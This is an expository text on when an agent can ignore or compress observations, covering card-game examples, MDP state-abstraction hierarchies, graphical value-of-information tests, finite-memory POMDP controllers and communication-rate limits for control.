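An inequality that holds for every pair also holds on average, so no rule that uses $Y$ has a lower expected cost than $g^*$. Blackwell's abstract, which the Celebratio archive reproduces, includes the condition that the pair of observations comes from a known distribution.

Usually the cost also depends on something hidden. The lecture notes *Dealing with observations* extend the principle to a cost $c(X,a,W)$, where the agent never sees $W$. The agent can still ignore $Y$ if $Y$ is independent of $W$ given $X$. Once the agent knows $X$, learning $Y$ does not change the probabilities of $W$, so it does not change the expected cost of any action. The first proof then applies to the expected costs.

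The notes illustrate decisions of this kind with a card game. A dealer shuffles four cards numbered 1 to 4, keeps one and gives one to a gambler, who looks at it and either folds or challenges. Folding pays nothing. A challenge wins a dollar if the gambler's card is higher and loses a dollar if it is lower. The average payoff of a challenge with cards 1, 2, 3 and 4 is −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1 dollars, respectively. The gambler should therefore challenge only with 3 or 4, which wins an average of 1/3 of a dollar per game.

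The gambler can ignore the weather because it is independent of the dealer's card. A glimpse that shows whether the dealer's card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4) is useful. The gambler can then challenge with a 2 when the dealer's card is low and fold with a 3 when it is high, which raises the average win to 1/2. A glimpse that shows only whether the dealer's card is odd or even also gives information about the card, but it doesn't raise the average win. With a 2, a challenge is worth 0 against an odd card and −1 against an even one, so folding remains a best action. With a 3, a challenge is worth +1 against an odd card and 0 against an even one, so challenging remains a best action. An observation that is independent of the hidden card is therefore useless, but so are some observations that depend on it.

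Constraints are an exception to the principle. *Dealing with observations* points out that acting at random never helps in an unconstrained problem but can help in a constrained one. Suppose the house lets the gambler challenge in at most 3/8 of games. A fixed rule based on the card alone can do no better than challenge with a 4, for an average win of 1/4. A gambler who also sees a coin flip can challenge with a 3 whenever the coin lands heads, which raises the average to 7/24. The coin carries no information about the cards, but it supplies the randomness that the constraint makes valuable. (An agent that can generate its own random numbers has no need of the coin.)

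### Keeping only the best action

The gambler only needs to remember whether the card is low or high, because the best action is to fold with a 1 or 2 and challenge with a 3 or 4. Mark Walsh (2026) states the general result in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*. For one decision with fixed payoffs, the coarsest compression that never changes the chosen action merges exactly those situations that have the same optimal action.

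The proof considers two cases. If a compression merges two situations with different optimal actions, the agent must act the same way in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If it merges only situations with the same optimal action, the agent can take that action in each group and is never wrong. When several actions tie, a fixed rule picks one. Walsh says this is a familiar idea from decision theory, not a new theorem, and applies it to what an agent should remember about the evidence behind a belief.

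If the optimal action is always unique, the compression must keep as many bits as the entropy of that action. The gambler's card has 2 bits of entropy and the best action has 1, so the compression can drop half of the information.

One of Walsh's examples shows how a plausible summary can fail this test. An agent holds two beliefs, each with a confidence of 0.90, but one comes from a clean source and the other from a fragile one. Acting on the belief is worth 0.50 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, while checking it first is worth 0.35 in both. The agent should therefore act on the first belief and check the second, but it can't tell them apart if it remembers only the confidence. If both cases are equally common, its best policy is then to check every time, which averages 0.35, compared with 0.425 for an agent that also remembers the source.

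The right compression also depends on the payoffs. If a lost challenge cost the gambler three dollars instead of one, challenging with a 3 would be worth $(1+1-3)/3 = -1/3$, and only a 4 would justify it. A summary that merges 3 and 4 would then no longer be enough. An agent that might face either set of payoffs can merge two cards only if they have the same best action under each set.

### Why this fails over several decisions

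Suppose a taxi takes one passenger, who phones to give a destination, north or south with equal probability, and does not mention it again. The driver has to collect the passenger and then choose a direction. The driver earns 20 for going to the right place and nothing for going to the wrong one.

The destination doesn't affect the first decision, because collecting the passenger is best in either case. A summary that keeps only the best current action therefore merges "north" and "south". At the second decision, the driver has to guess and earns 10 on average instead of 20.

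Information that does not change the current action can still matter by changing what the agent remembers. Mark Walsh therefore restricts his result to single decisions and leaves the version for repeated decisions as an open problem. Keeping all the information may not be best either. In a small simulation of repeated decisions, Walsh (2026), in *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, found that controllers with a fixed, high level of detail made the most accurate commitments but earned less than controllers that adjusted their level of detail. Part of the gap arises because the simulation penalizes detail. The rest arises because a controller that distinguishes more situations has less experience of each to learn from.

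Blackwell's principle does extend to several decisions if the cost at each step includes the future. Mahajan shows how this works when the agent sees the full state $X_t$ at every step. At the last of three steps, the cost depends only on $X_3$ and the action, so the agent can ignore everything earlier and follow some rule $g_3(X_3)$. For the second step, he adds the expected later cost to the immediate one:

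$$\tilde c_2(x,a) = c_2(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[c_3(X_3, g_3(X_3)) \mid X_2 = x, A_2 = a\right]$$

By the Markov property, this combined cost depends only on the current state and action, so the principle applies again and the agent can ignore the first state. In the taxi, the destination affects the second reward, so the state at the second step must include it. A driver who can't observe the destination at that step must remember it.

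### Five ways to merge states

Many agents see the full state at every step but still benefit from treating some states as the same, because learning about a few groups takes less experience than learning about millions of states. This setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP with no hidden state. If the taxi's screen always shows the destination, the driver can safely ignore the destination until the pick-up and read it then. Forgetting is no longer a danger, but merging states can still lead the agent to work out the wrong policy.

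In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman arranged the known ways of merging states into a hierarchy of five levels. They summarise it, with Thomas Walsh as first author, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The finest level is bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives its definition: a grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

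$$r(s,a) = r(s',a)$$

$$\Pr(\text{next state is in } C \mid s,a) = \Pr(\text{next state is in } C \mid s',a)$$

Two states in the same group must give the same reward and the same chance of moving to each group, though they may lead to different states within a group. These are the reward and self-prediction conditions for an information state, applied to a visible state. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a room with dirty dishes, where a bisimulation can group observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

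Each further level requires less agreement between states, so more of them can be merged. Thomas Walsh and colleagues report results for planning with the merged states and for learning with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience.

| States in a group must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics (bisimulation) | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
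| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action when the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Best actions are correct, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

The boundary falls between the last two rows because planning uses the values of future states. A planner that treats a group $z$ as one state averages over its members with some weights $w(s)$:

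$$\bar Q(z,a) = \sum_{s \in z} w(s) \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar V(\phi(s')) \right]$$

Here $\phi(s')$ is the group that contains $s'$. Suppose the states in each group share a best action and its value, and set $\bar V(z)$ to that value. The bracketed expression is then the true value of action $a$ in state $s$, so $\bar Q(z,a)$ is an average of true values. Every term in that average equals $\bar V(z)$ for the shared best action and is at most $\bar V(z)$ for any other action. The planner therefore picks the right action, and the values it computes match the ones assumed.

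The same argument explains the odd entry for Q-learning. During learning, the weights depend on how often the agent visits each state, so they shift as its behaviour changes. The estimates for inferior actions can shift with them, but an average of values no higher than the best action's value cannot exceed that value. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed, the weights and estimates settle.

When states share only a best action, their values can differ, and no single $\bar V(z)$ is right for the whole group. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small counterexample. With its two equivalent starting states combined into one, it has a start and two rooms:

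| Where the agent is | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | earns 0, leads to the rich room | earns 1, leads to the poor room |
| Rich room | earns 3, ends | earns 3, ends |
| Poor room | earns 0, ends | earns 1, ends |

The best plan is to take action a and then action b, for a total of 3. Action b is a best action in both rooms, so the coarsest level of the hierarchy merges them into one room with a single value $v$. At the start, action a then seems to be worth $0 + v$ and action b $1 + v$. The agent chooses b whatever $v$ is, and gets a total of 2. More experience would not correct the mistake, because any change in $v$ affects both options equally. The merged states can still express the best plan, so a designer who already knew it could safely use them to carry it out.

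Thomas Walsh and colleagues compare three levels in a grid world whose state consists of two coordinates, $X$ and $Y$, a colour and a counter. The agent can increase the counter for a fixed cost or change the colour for a cost that depends on the current colour, but neither helps it reach the goal. Preserving the value of every action requires the coordinates and the colour, because the colour affects the cost of changing it. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, since changing the colour is never the best action. Preserving the best action alone requires only $X$, and planning with $X$ alone gives a suboptimal policy. The fourth level is therefore the coarsest that guarantees optimal planning. (Agreement can also be approximate, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) bounds the resulting loss for four types of merging.)

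Jong and Stone found a way to get some of the coarsest level's benefit without its risk. They used a taxi simulation with 500 states, in which the destination matters only once the passenger is on board. They ran Q-learning 25 times and used a statistical test to check, at individual states, whether one action was best for every destination. The test correctly found the destination irrelevant while the passenger was waiting at one corner of the grid. With the passenger on board, it found the destination relevant everywhere except in four squares where driving north is always right.

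They then put each simplification inside an option rather than merging the states outright. An option is a temporary policy that the agent can choose as if it were a single action. The agent learns the value of choosing an option as it would for any other action, so if the simplification is harmful in some states, the agent learns not to use the option there.

Jong and Stone also warn against testing variables one at a time and dropping all those that pass. If the state contains two copies of the destination, each copy passes the test because the other remains, but dropping both removes information the agent needs.

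### Testing an observation on a graph

All these tests need values or probabilities that a designer may not have. A graph of which variables influence which is often easier to draw, and is sometimes enough to prove that an observation is useless. An influence diagram is such a graph, with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding.

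Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their imagined group of students, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor observes the student's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction:

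$$\text{race} \to \text{school} \to \text{education} \to \text{grade} \to \text{accuracy} \leftarrow \text{prediction}$$

The test asks whether an observation could still reveal anything about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. It checks every path between the observation and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Two rules determine whether a path is blocked:

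- In a chain $A \to B \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, knowing $B$ blocks the path.
- In a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the path is blocked unless the agent knows $B$ or something that $B$ influences. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but they become informative about each other once the driver knows that the car won't start.

If every path is blocked, the observation $X$ is d-separated from the utility. Write $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ for everything the agent observes before decision $D$, and $U^D$ for the utilities that $D$ can influence. The observation is useless if

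$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Lauritzen and Nilsson used this condition in 2001 and called such observations nonrequisite.

The path from the high school through education and grade to accuracy contains no variable that the predictor observes, so it is open and the school may be useful. Gender has an arrow only into the prediction. One path runs from gender through the prediction to accuracy. It is a chain, so knowing the prediction blocks it. Another path runs from gender to the prediction, back to the school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. Knowing the prediction opens this path at the prediction, which is a collider, but knowing the school blocks it at the school, which is a fork. Gender is therefore useless to this predictor.

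The result depends on what else the agent observes. Adding race would not help a predictor that already uses the school as an input, because the school blocks the path. If the university removed the school from the inputs, race would pass the test and could improve the predictions.

If the test rules an observation out, the observation is worthless for any probabilities and payoffs that fit the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that any observation the test does not rule out would be valuable under some probabilities and payoffs, so no test based on the graph alone can correctly rule out more. Such an observation may still be worthless under the actual probabilities and payoffs. In the card game, seeing whether the dealer's card is odd and seeing whether it is low have the same graph. The test rules out neither, but the first is worth nothing and the second is worth 1/6 of a dollar per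 game.

With several decisions, one has to apply the test repeatedly. For example, a robot might observe how dark a room is and then decide whether to switch on a lamp. The darkness and the lamp both affect a camera's picture of a pressure gauge. The robot then sees the picture, receives the exact pressure over a wire, and decides whether to open a valve. Only the pressure and the valve affect the utility. The picture is useless for the valve decision because the robot already knows the pressure. Until one removes the arrow from the picture to the valve decision, the darkness still seems potentially useful, because it affects the picture and the picture might affect that decision. Once the arrow is removed, the lamp can no longer influence the utility, so the robot doesn't need to observe the darkness either.

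van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, prove that this procedure is also the best possible for a graph. Removing useless arrows one by one gives the same final graph in any order, and a chance variable can be valuable to a decision exactly when its arrow survives. The result does not cover memories of the agent's own past decisions. Such a memory can pass the test and still be worthless, because an agent that always makes the same optimal first choice has no need to look it up later.

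Their theorem also requires the diagram to be soluble, meaning the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This is always true for an agent that remembers all its observations and decisions, but may not be for one that compresses its history. Suppose the taxi driver writes a single mark on a notepad after the phone call and later sees only the mark. The best way to read the mark depends on the rule for writing it, so the diagram is not soluble and the theorem does not apply. A designer can therefore use the graphical test to find which observations a full-memory agent could ignore, but not to decide what an agent with a small memory should write down.

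### Variables that the agent can't influence

An exogenous variable is a part of the state that the agent's actions do not influence. Write the state as $(s,x)$, where $x$ is exogenous. If $x$ affects neither the reward nor the way $s$ changes, the agent can drop it without loss, because grouping states by $s$ alone satisfies both conditions for a bisimulation. Wallpaper and background noise can usually be dropped for this reason. An exogenous variable that affects the reward or the way $s$ changes may still matter to the agent's decisions, even though the agent cannot change it.

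The agent can sometimes drop $x$ even though it affects the reward. Suppose a robot restocks shelves and its reward is the shop's takings, which are higher in good weather by an amount that does not depend on the shelves. The reward is then $g(s,a) + f(x)$. If the weather does not affect how the shelves empty, the value of each action also splits into two parts:

$$Q^*(s,x,a) = G(s,a) + F(x)$$

The function $F(x)$ is the expected discounted sum of all future weather effects. It is the same for every action, so it can't change which one is best, and the robot can safely ignore the weather here. Only the coarsest level of the hierarchy drops the weather. Bisimulation, for example, keeps it because sunny and rainy states have different rewards. The graphical test also lets the robot ignore the weather, provided the designer draws $f(x)$ as a separate utility node. The test covers only utilities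 that the robot's decisions influence, and they do not influence that node.

This separation fails if the weather changes what the robot should do, for example because umbrellas sell out when it rains. Similarly, a driver cannot influence a traffic light but has to see it to know whether to stop. Van Merwijk and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a fair coin determines which of two actions earns the agent a reward of 1. The agent earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it does not. An encoder trained to keep only what the agent can control would discard the coin and the traffic light along with the wallpaper.

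Even a variable that the agent controls can be unnecessary. In the grid world of Thomas Walsh and colleagues, the agent can raise a counter whenever it likes, but it can ignore the counter because the counter affects nothing else.

Under partial observability, even a variable that influences nothing can be worth keeping. Suppose a lorry hides the traffic light, but the driver can see its reflection in a shop window. The reflection has no effect on the light, the traffic or the reward. It is useful only because it reveals the colour of the light, and it becomes useless once the driver can see the light directly.

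## How much memory does near-optimal control need?

A taxi driver who can write a single mark on a notepad has one bit of memory, which is enough to record one of two destinations. With four equally likely destinations, the driver would go to the wrong place at least half the time, however they used the mark.

A finite-state controller is a policy whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, give the controller $B$ bits, so its memory $z_t$ has at most $2^B$ values. At each step the controller receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$ based on $z_t$ and $o_t$. It then computes its next memory value from $z_t$, $o_t$ and $a_t$. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy that uses the full history, and $V^*(B)$ the best value that $B$-bit controllers can achieve. The loss due to limited memory alone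 is

$$D(B) = V^* - V^*(B)$$

If $D(B) = 0$, then $B$ bits are enough for optimal control. (A limit on how many bits the sensors deliver at each step is a separate constraint.)

The current observation does not count towards the $B$ bits. In the five-value table for the tiger problem, each memory value determined one action, as in the controllers that *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes. If the agent can also use its latest report, its memory only has to hold the lead before that report, which is −1, 0 or 1. Two bits are enough to store these three values.

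### Why exact planning is hard

In principle, one could calculate $D(B)$ by finding the best policy with full memory and the best policy with $B$ bits. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that when the agent sees the full state, linear programming finds policies for many planning problems in polynomial time, if the states are listed explicitly. But under partial observability, the best action can depend on the whole history. With three actions and two observations, there are more than $10^{15}$ possible histories after 20 steps.

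Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-hard. Later work showed that even getting within a fixed error of the optimal value is PSPACE-hard, according to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). For infinite horizons, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy exceeds a given value. The problem is undecidable even when the agent observes nothing. A plan is then just a sequence of actions, and asking whether a good plan exists amounts to asking whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some string with high enough probability, which is known to be undecidable.

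Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no optimal policy with a short description. Golowich and colleagues extend this result to near-optimal policies under a stronger assumption. A controller with very few bits of memory can be written as a small table, so it always has a short description. Some POMDPs therefore need a large memory even for near-optimal control.

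Restricting memory does not make planning easy either. Finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard, and that policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the full history.

### A lower bound on the loss

Kutay and colleagues avoid solving the POMDP twice. They look for beliefs that a controller needs to tell apart, then calculate how often a small memory forces it to confuse them.

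The main tool is a decision witness, which is a set of $N$ labeled regions of belief. Whenever the agent's true belief is in one of these regions, a single action is best, and any other action loses at least $\eta$ in value. For any given observation, different labels must have different best actions. Beliefs outside the regions don't affect the bound. In the taxi example with four destinations and four roads, the labels are the destinations, and $\eta$ is the fare of 20 that the driver loses by taking the wrong road.

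Let $\Theta_t$ be the label at step $t$, and let $E_t$ be the event that the belief has a label and the observation is one that the witness covers. Every controller with memory $z_t$ then loses at least

$$\gamma^t \,\eta\, P(E_t) \left[ \frac{H(\Theta_t \mid o_t) - I(\Theta_t; z_t \mid o_t) - 1}{\log_2 N} \right]_+$$

where the entropy and the mutual information are both conditional on $E_t$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The discount $\gamma^t$ makes later mistakes count for less. The margin $\eta$ is the cost of a mistake, and $P(E_t)$ is the probability that the agent is in a situation where a mistake costs that much.

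The bracket is a lower bound on the probability that the controller gets the label wrong. It comes from Fano's inequality, which relates uncertainty to errors. Suppose one guesses the label from the memory and the observation, and is wrong with probability $p$. It takes at most 1 bit to say whether the guess was right, and at most $\log_2 N$ further bits to give the true label when it was wrong. The uncertainty left after seeing the memory and the observation is therefore at most $1 + p\log_2 N$, which rearranges to

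$$p \ge \frac{H(\Theta_t \mid z_t, o_t) - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

The numerator is the same as in the bracket, by the definition of mutual information. A memory with $2^B$ values can provide at most $B$ bits of information about the label, so the error probability is at least $(H(\Theta_t \mid o_t) - B - 1)/\log_2 N$. If the current observation already reveals the label, $H(\Theta_t \mid o_t)$ is zero and the agent needs no memory for this decision.

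The bound holds for one step, and we can add the bounds for different steps because the total loss is the discounted sum of each action's loss.

### A case with an exact answer

Kutay and colleagues work out $D(B)$ exactly for a tracking problem. An object moves around a ring of $K$ positions by a random amount at each step. The agent must name its current position, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The first reading is a beacon, which gives the position. After that, each reading is a beacon with probability $q$. Otherwise it is an odometry reading, which gives only the distance and direction of the latest move. (The general version also erases some of the readings.)

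An agent that remembers the previous position can add the latest move to it, so it is always right. With a discount of 0.9, it earns 10 in total. An agent with less memory is still right whenever it gets a beacon, but after an odometry reading, all $K$ positions are equally likely unless its memory narrows them down.

Fano's inequality is too weak to give the exact loss here. A simple count does better. Once the agent knows the latest move, each of its $2^B$ memory values leads it to name one position, so it can be right for at most $2^B$ of the $K$ equally likely positions. It is therefore wrong with probability at least $1 - 2^B/K$. Odometry readings arrive with probability $1-q$ at every step after the first, and adding up the discounted losses gives

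$$D(B) = \frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right)$$

whenever $2^B$ divides $K$. With 16 positions, a beacon probability of 0.2 and a discount of 0.9, the factor in front is 7.2.

| Bits of memory | Loss guaranteed by Fano's inequality | Actual loss $D(B)$, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit of memory saves twice as much as the one before, from 0.45 for the first to 3.6 for the fourth. A designer who added only one bit to a memoryless tracker could easily conclude that memory was hardly worth having. In a compressed copy of coin flips, by contrast, the first bits remove the most errors.

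Kutay and colleagues construct a controller that achieves these losses. With 2 bits, it stores the remainder when the position is divided by 4. After an odometry reading of +1, it adds 1 to the remainder, so the stored remainder is always correct and the controller has a one-in-four chance of naming the right position. Storing which quarter of the ring the object is in would also take 2 bits but would work less well. Unlike the remainder, the quarter fails the consistency test for merging memory values, because a move of +1 may or may not carry the object into the next quarter.

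Remembering the remainder works well only because the reward depends on exact matches. Positions 0 and 8 have the same remainder but lie on opposite sides of the ring. If the agent earned partial credit for a near miss, remembering the quarter could work better.

The second example is less convincing. An agent must use noisy binary signals to identify which of $K$ sources is active, and each source produces ones at its own rate. The lower bound on loss applies once a source has been active for $n$ steps, and it includes a factor of $\gamma^{n-1}$. For a 1-bit memory, the bound is positive only if $K$ is at least 9. With that many sources, some rates must be close together, and the bound then requires $n$ to exceed 1,800. At a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed loss is below $10^{-80}$. The example shows that one can construct a witness for a different kind of problem, but the bound gives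 almost no information about how much memory the agent needs.

### Building a small memory

The same paper also proposes a way to build good controllers, called RECAP. It is a quantizer, meaning that it replaces each belief with the closest one on a short list. The list has at most $2^B$ beliefs, and the memory stores only the number of the current one. Each stored belief describes the hidden state just before the next observation arrives. At each step, the controller does the following:

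1. It mixes the stored belief with a small share $\delta$ of a fixed distribution that gives every state some probability. Otherwise, the controller could receive an observation that the stored belief had ruled out, and Bayes' rule would divide by zero.
2. It corrects the mixture by Bayes' rule, using the new observation.
3. A planner chooses an action for the corrected belief.
4. The controller predicts the next state from the corrected belief and the action.
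5. It replaces the prediction with the closest belief on the list and stores that belief's number.

To choose the list, RECAP first simulates the POMDP and collects 256 beliefs. It picks a widely spread subset, then tries swapping beliefs in and out, keeping swaps that lower a score. The score combines three errors: the distance from the collected beliefs to the list, the corresponding distance after one more step of the controller, and the value lost when the planner chooses an action for the stored belief instead of the true one. The last error has the largest weight because the lower bound shows that merging two beliefs hurts performance when they need different actions.

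For rewards between 0 and $R$, Kutay and colleagues prove that the controller's value loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4R}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} + \Lambda\left(\frac{e_0}{1-\gamma\Lambda} + \frac{\gamma(\beta + e)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\Lambda)}\right)\right]$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | The value the planner misses by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead |
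| $\beta$ | The largest change in a corrected belief caused by the mixing in step 1 |
| $\Lambda$ | The most that a Bayes correction can magnify an error in the stored belief |
| $e_0$ | The error from replacing the initial belief with one on the list |
| $e$ | The largest such error at later steps |

The prediction in step 4 adds no error of its own, because applying the same action to two beliefs never moves them further apart. But the Bayes correction can turn a small error in the stored belief into a large one if the observation is unlikely.

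The theorem requires $\gamma\Lambda < 1$, so that errors do not grow faster than the discount shrinks them. The experiments do not meet this condition. They use $\delta = 0.02$, which makes $\Lambda$ at least 98, so the theorem would apply only with a discount below about 0.01. With a discount of 0.9 and two equally likely observations, $\delta$ would have to exceed 0.78, and mixing that strong would erase most of what the controller remembered. The experiments also use a different planner from the theorem's. The bound helps explain the design but doesn't guarantee any of the measured results.

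### How well it works

Kutay and colleagues tested RECAP on 11 standard POMDPs with 2 to 4 bits of memory, running 3,000 episodes for each method on each problem. They compared it with five other ways of choosing the list and with a window of recent observations, using the same planner for all the methods. RECAP was best outright on five problems, tied for best on four, and second on the other two. One of its five outright leads was only 0.1%.

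| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Best other method with the same memory | Window | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| network | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |

On eight of the 11 problems, RECAP scored within 1% of a planner that used the full belief. One of these was "shuttle", in which a spacecraft docks at stations that produce ambiguous observations. The window scored zero there, but it could hold only one observation at a time, because the problem has five possible observations and the memory had only eight values.

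RECAP failed most clearly on "4x5x2", a two-level grid with 39 states and ambiguous landmarks, where it scored 0.60 and the full belief scored 2.08. A better 4-bit controller might exist, so this doesn't show that 4 bits are too few. The paper does not compute its lower bound for any of the 11 problems, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the gap is $D(4)$ and how much is due to RECAP. On "1d_noisy", another 3-bit memory matched the full belief, so RECAP's shortfall there came from its choice of list. The comparison also leaves out algorithms that search over controllers directly.

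### When recent observations are enough

A window of recent observations and actions is the simplest memory to build, and it requires no model of the environment. However, it keeps recent information whether or not it is useful. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last two reports of the current game and opens a door when they agree. It will open a door after "right, left, left", although left leads by only one report. This agent's average reward is about 0.67 per step, compared with about 1.1 for an agent that remembers the lead.

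Kutay and colleagues prove a similar result for a problem in which an agent guesses a hidden label from a stream of noisy binary readings. The agent always knows how many readings have arrived since the label last changed. With 3 bits of memory, it can count the ones among up to seven readings, which is enough for optimal decisions. If the agent instead uses those 3 bits to store the three readings before the current one, it can't distinguish 0000001 from 1110001, although the best guess is 0 after the first and 1 after the second.

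A window is enough when older information stops mattering. The belief update has filter stability if two agents with different initial beliefs come to hold nearly equal beliefs after taking the same actions and receiving the same observations over time. An agent can then start its window from any belief and still end up close to the true belief. Filter stability can arise because the state changes at random or because new observations reveal the state.

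Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, give a condition that relies on random changes in the state. For any two states, add up the smaller of the two probabilities of each possible next state. The lowest total over all pairs of states and all actions is the overlap $\delta_T$. The overlap $\delta_O$ is the same quantity for observations. The average gap between the two agents' beliefs after $n$ steps is then at most $2\alpha^n$, where

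$$\alpha = (1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_O)$$

In a version of the tiger problem where the agent hears a report at every step and the tiger switches doors with probability 0.3 between reports, $\delta_T = 0.6$, $\delta_O = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.68$. After ten steps, the two beliefs differ by at most 0.04 on average. If the tiger never moves, $\delta_T = 0$ and $\alpha = 1.7$, so the condition fails.

Kara and Yüksel use this to bound the loss from planning with a window. The loss is at most a constant times the average gap between the true belief and the belief computed from the window, so it shrinks exponentially as the window grows. The belief computed from the window therefore acts as an approximate information state. The bound requires a discount below $1/(4c+1)$, where $c$ measures how strongly the next belief depends on the current one. If $c$ is 1, the discount must be below 0.2, which makes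 the agent very short-sighted. Long windows also take a lot of memory. With two observations and three actions, a window that reaches back ten steps has about 121 million possible values, so storing one takes 27 bits.

Golowich and colleagues make no assumption about how the state changes, and instead require the observations to be informative. Let $O^\top b$ be the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts. A POMDP is $\omega$-observable if, for any two beliefs,

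$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \omega \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. Beliefs that are far apart must therefore predict noticeably different observations. For example, a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\omega = 1/2$. The designer of a robot can often improve its sensors but usually can't change the physics of its surroundings, so this condition may be easier to meet.

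With $S$ hidden states, the average gap between the true belief and the belief of an agent that started with equal probabilities is at most $(1-\omega^4)^t S$ after $t$ steps. This bound applies to the tiger that never moves. Reports that are right 85% of the time give $\omega = 0.7$, so the average gap is at most 0.13 after ten reports and 0.01 after twenty. Older reports stop mattering because the newer ones are enough to locate the tiger.

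The required window length grows only logarithmically with the accuracy, the number of states and the horizon. Planning over all such windows takes quasipolynomial time, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this class.

Observability is a stronger condition than every pair of states having different observation probabilities. Suppose state 1 always produces A, state 2 always produces B, and state 3 produces either with equal probability. Any two of these states are distinguishable, but an agent that considers states 1 and 2 equally likely expects the same observations as one that is certain of state 3. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when only the weaker condition holds. Observability also requires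 at least as many possible observations as states, so the row of four cells with two observations does not qualify.

A window can still work when both conditions fail. In the tracking problem, suppose the object moves at most one place at a time. Distant positions then have no next position in common, and an odometry reading carries no information about where on the ring the object is. But a beacon reading makes all earlier readings irrelevant, and the last ten readings include one with probability 0.89. An agent that uses only these ten readings is right about 90% of the time in the long run. But storing the nine earlier readings takes about 38 bits, while an agent that remembers the position needs only 4 bits and is always right.

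## How many bits per step must reach the controller?

A memory of $B$ bits limits what an agent can carry from one step to the next. A different limit applies when the sensors and the controller are in separate places and the link between them carries only a few bits per step. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, give the examples of remotely operated drones and robots on congested wireless networks. An encoder at the sensor end observes the state and sends a short message, and the controller must act at once, using the messages it has received so far. Even if both ends have unlimited memory, some systems need a minimum bit rate over the link just to stay under control, whatever the designer wants them to do.

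### Growth against bits

Take a system whose state is a single number, with a target of zero:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. If $|a| > 1$, the system is unstable, like a broom balanced upright. Any deviation grows by a factor of $|a|$ at each step unless the controller corrects it.

Suppose there is no disturbance and the controller knows only that the state lies in an interval of length $L$. The dynamics stretch this interval to $|a|L$. The action can shift it but can't shrink it. The next message has $R$ bits and so can take $2^R$ values, which divide the interval into at most $2^R$ pieces. At least one piece has a length of $|a|L/2^R$ or more, so the controller can be sure of reducing its uncertainty only if

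$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

A disturbance that can take any value in a range of width $\omega$ adds to the growth. If the pieces are equal, the length becomes

$$L_{t+1} = \frac{|a| L_t + \omega}{2^R}$$

With $a = 2$ and $\omega = 1$, one bit per step is not quite enough, because the interval grows by 0.5 at every step. With two bits per step, its length settles at 0.5, and with three bits at about 0.17.

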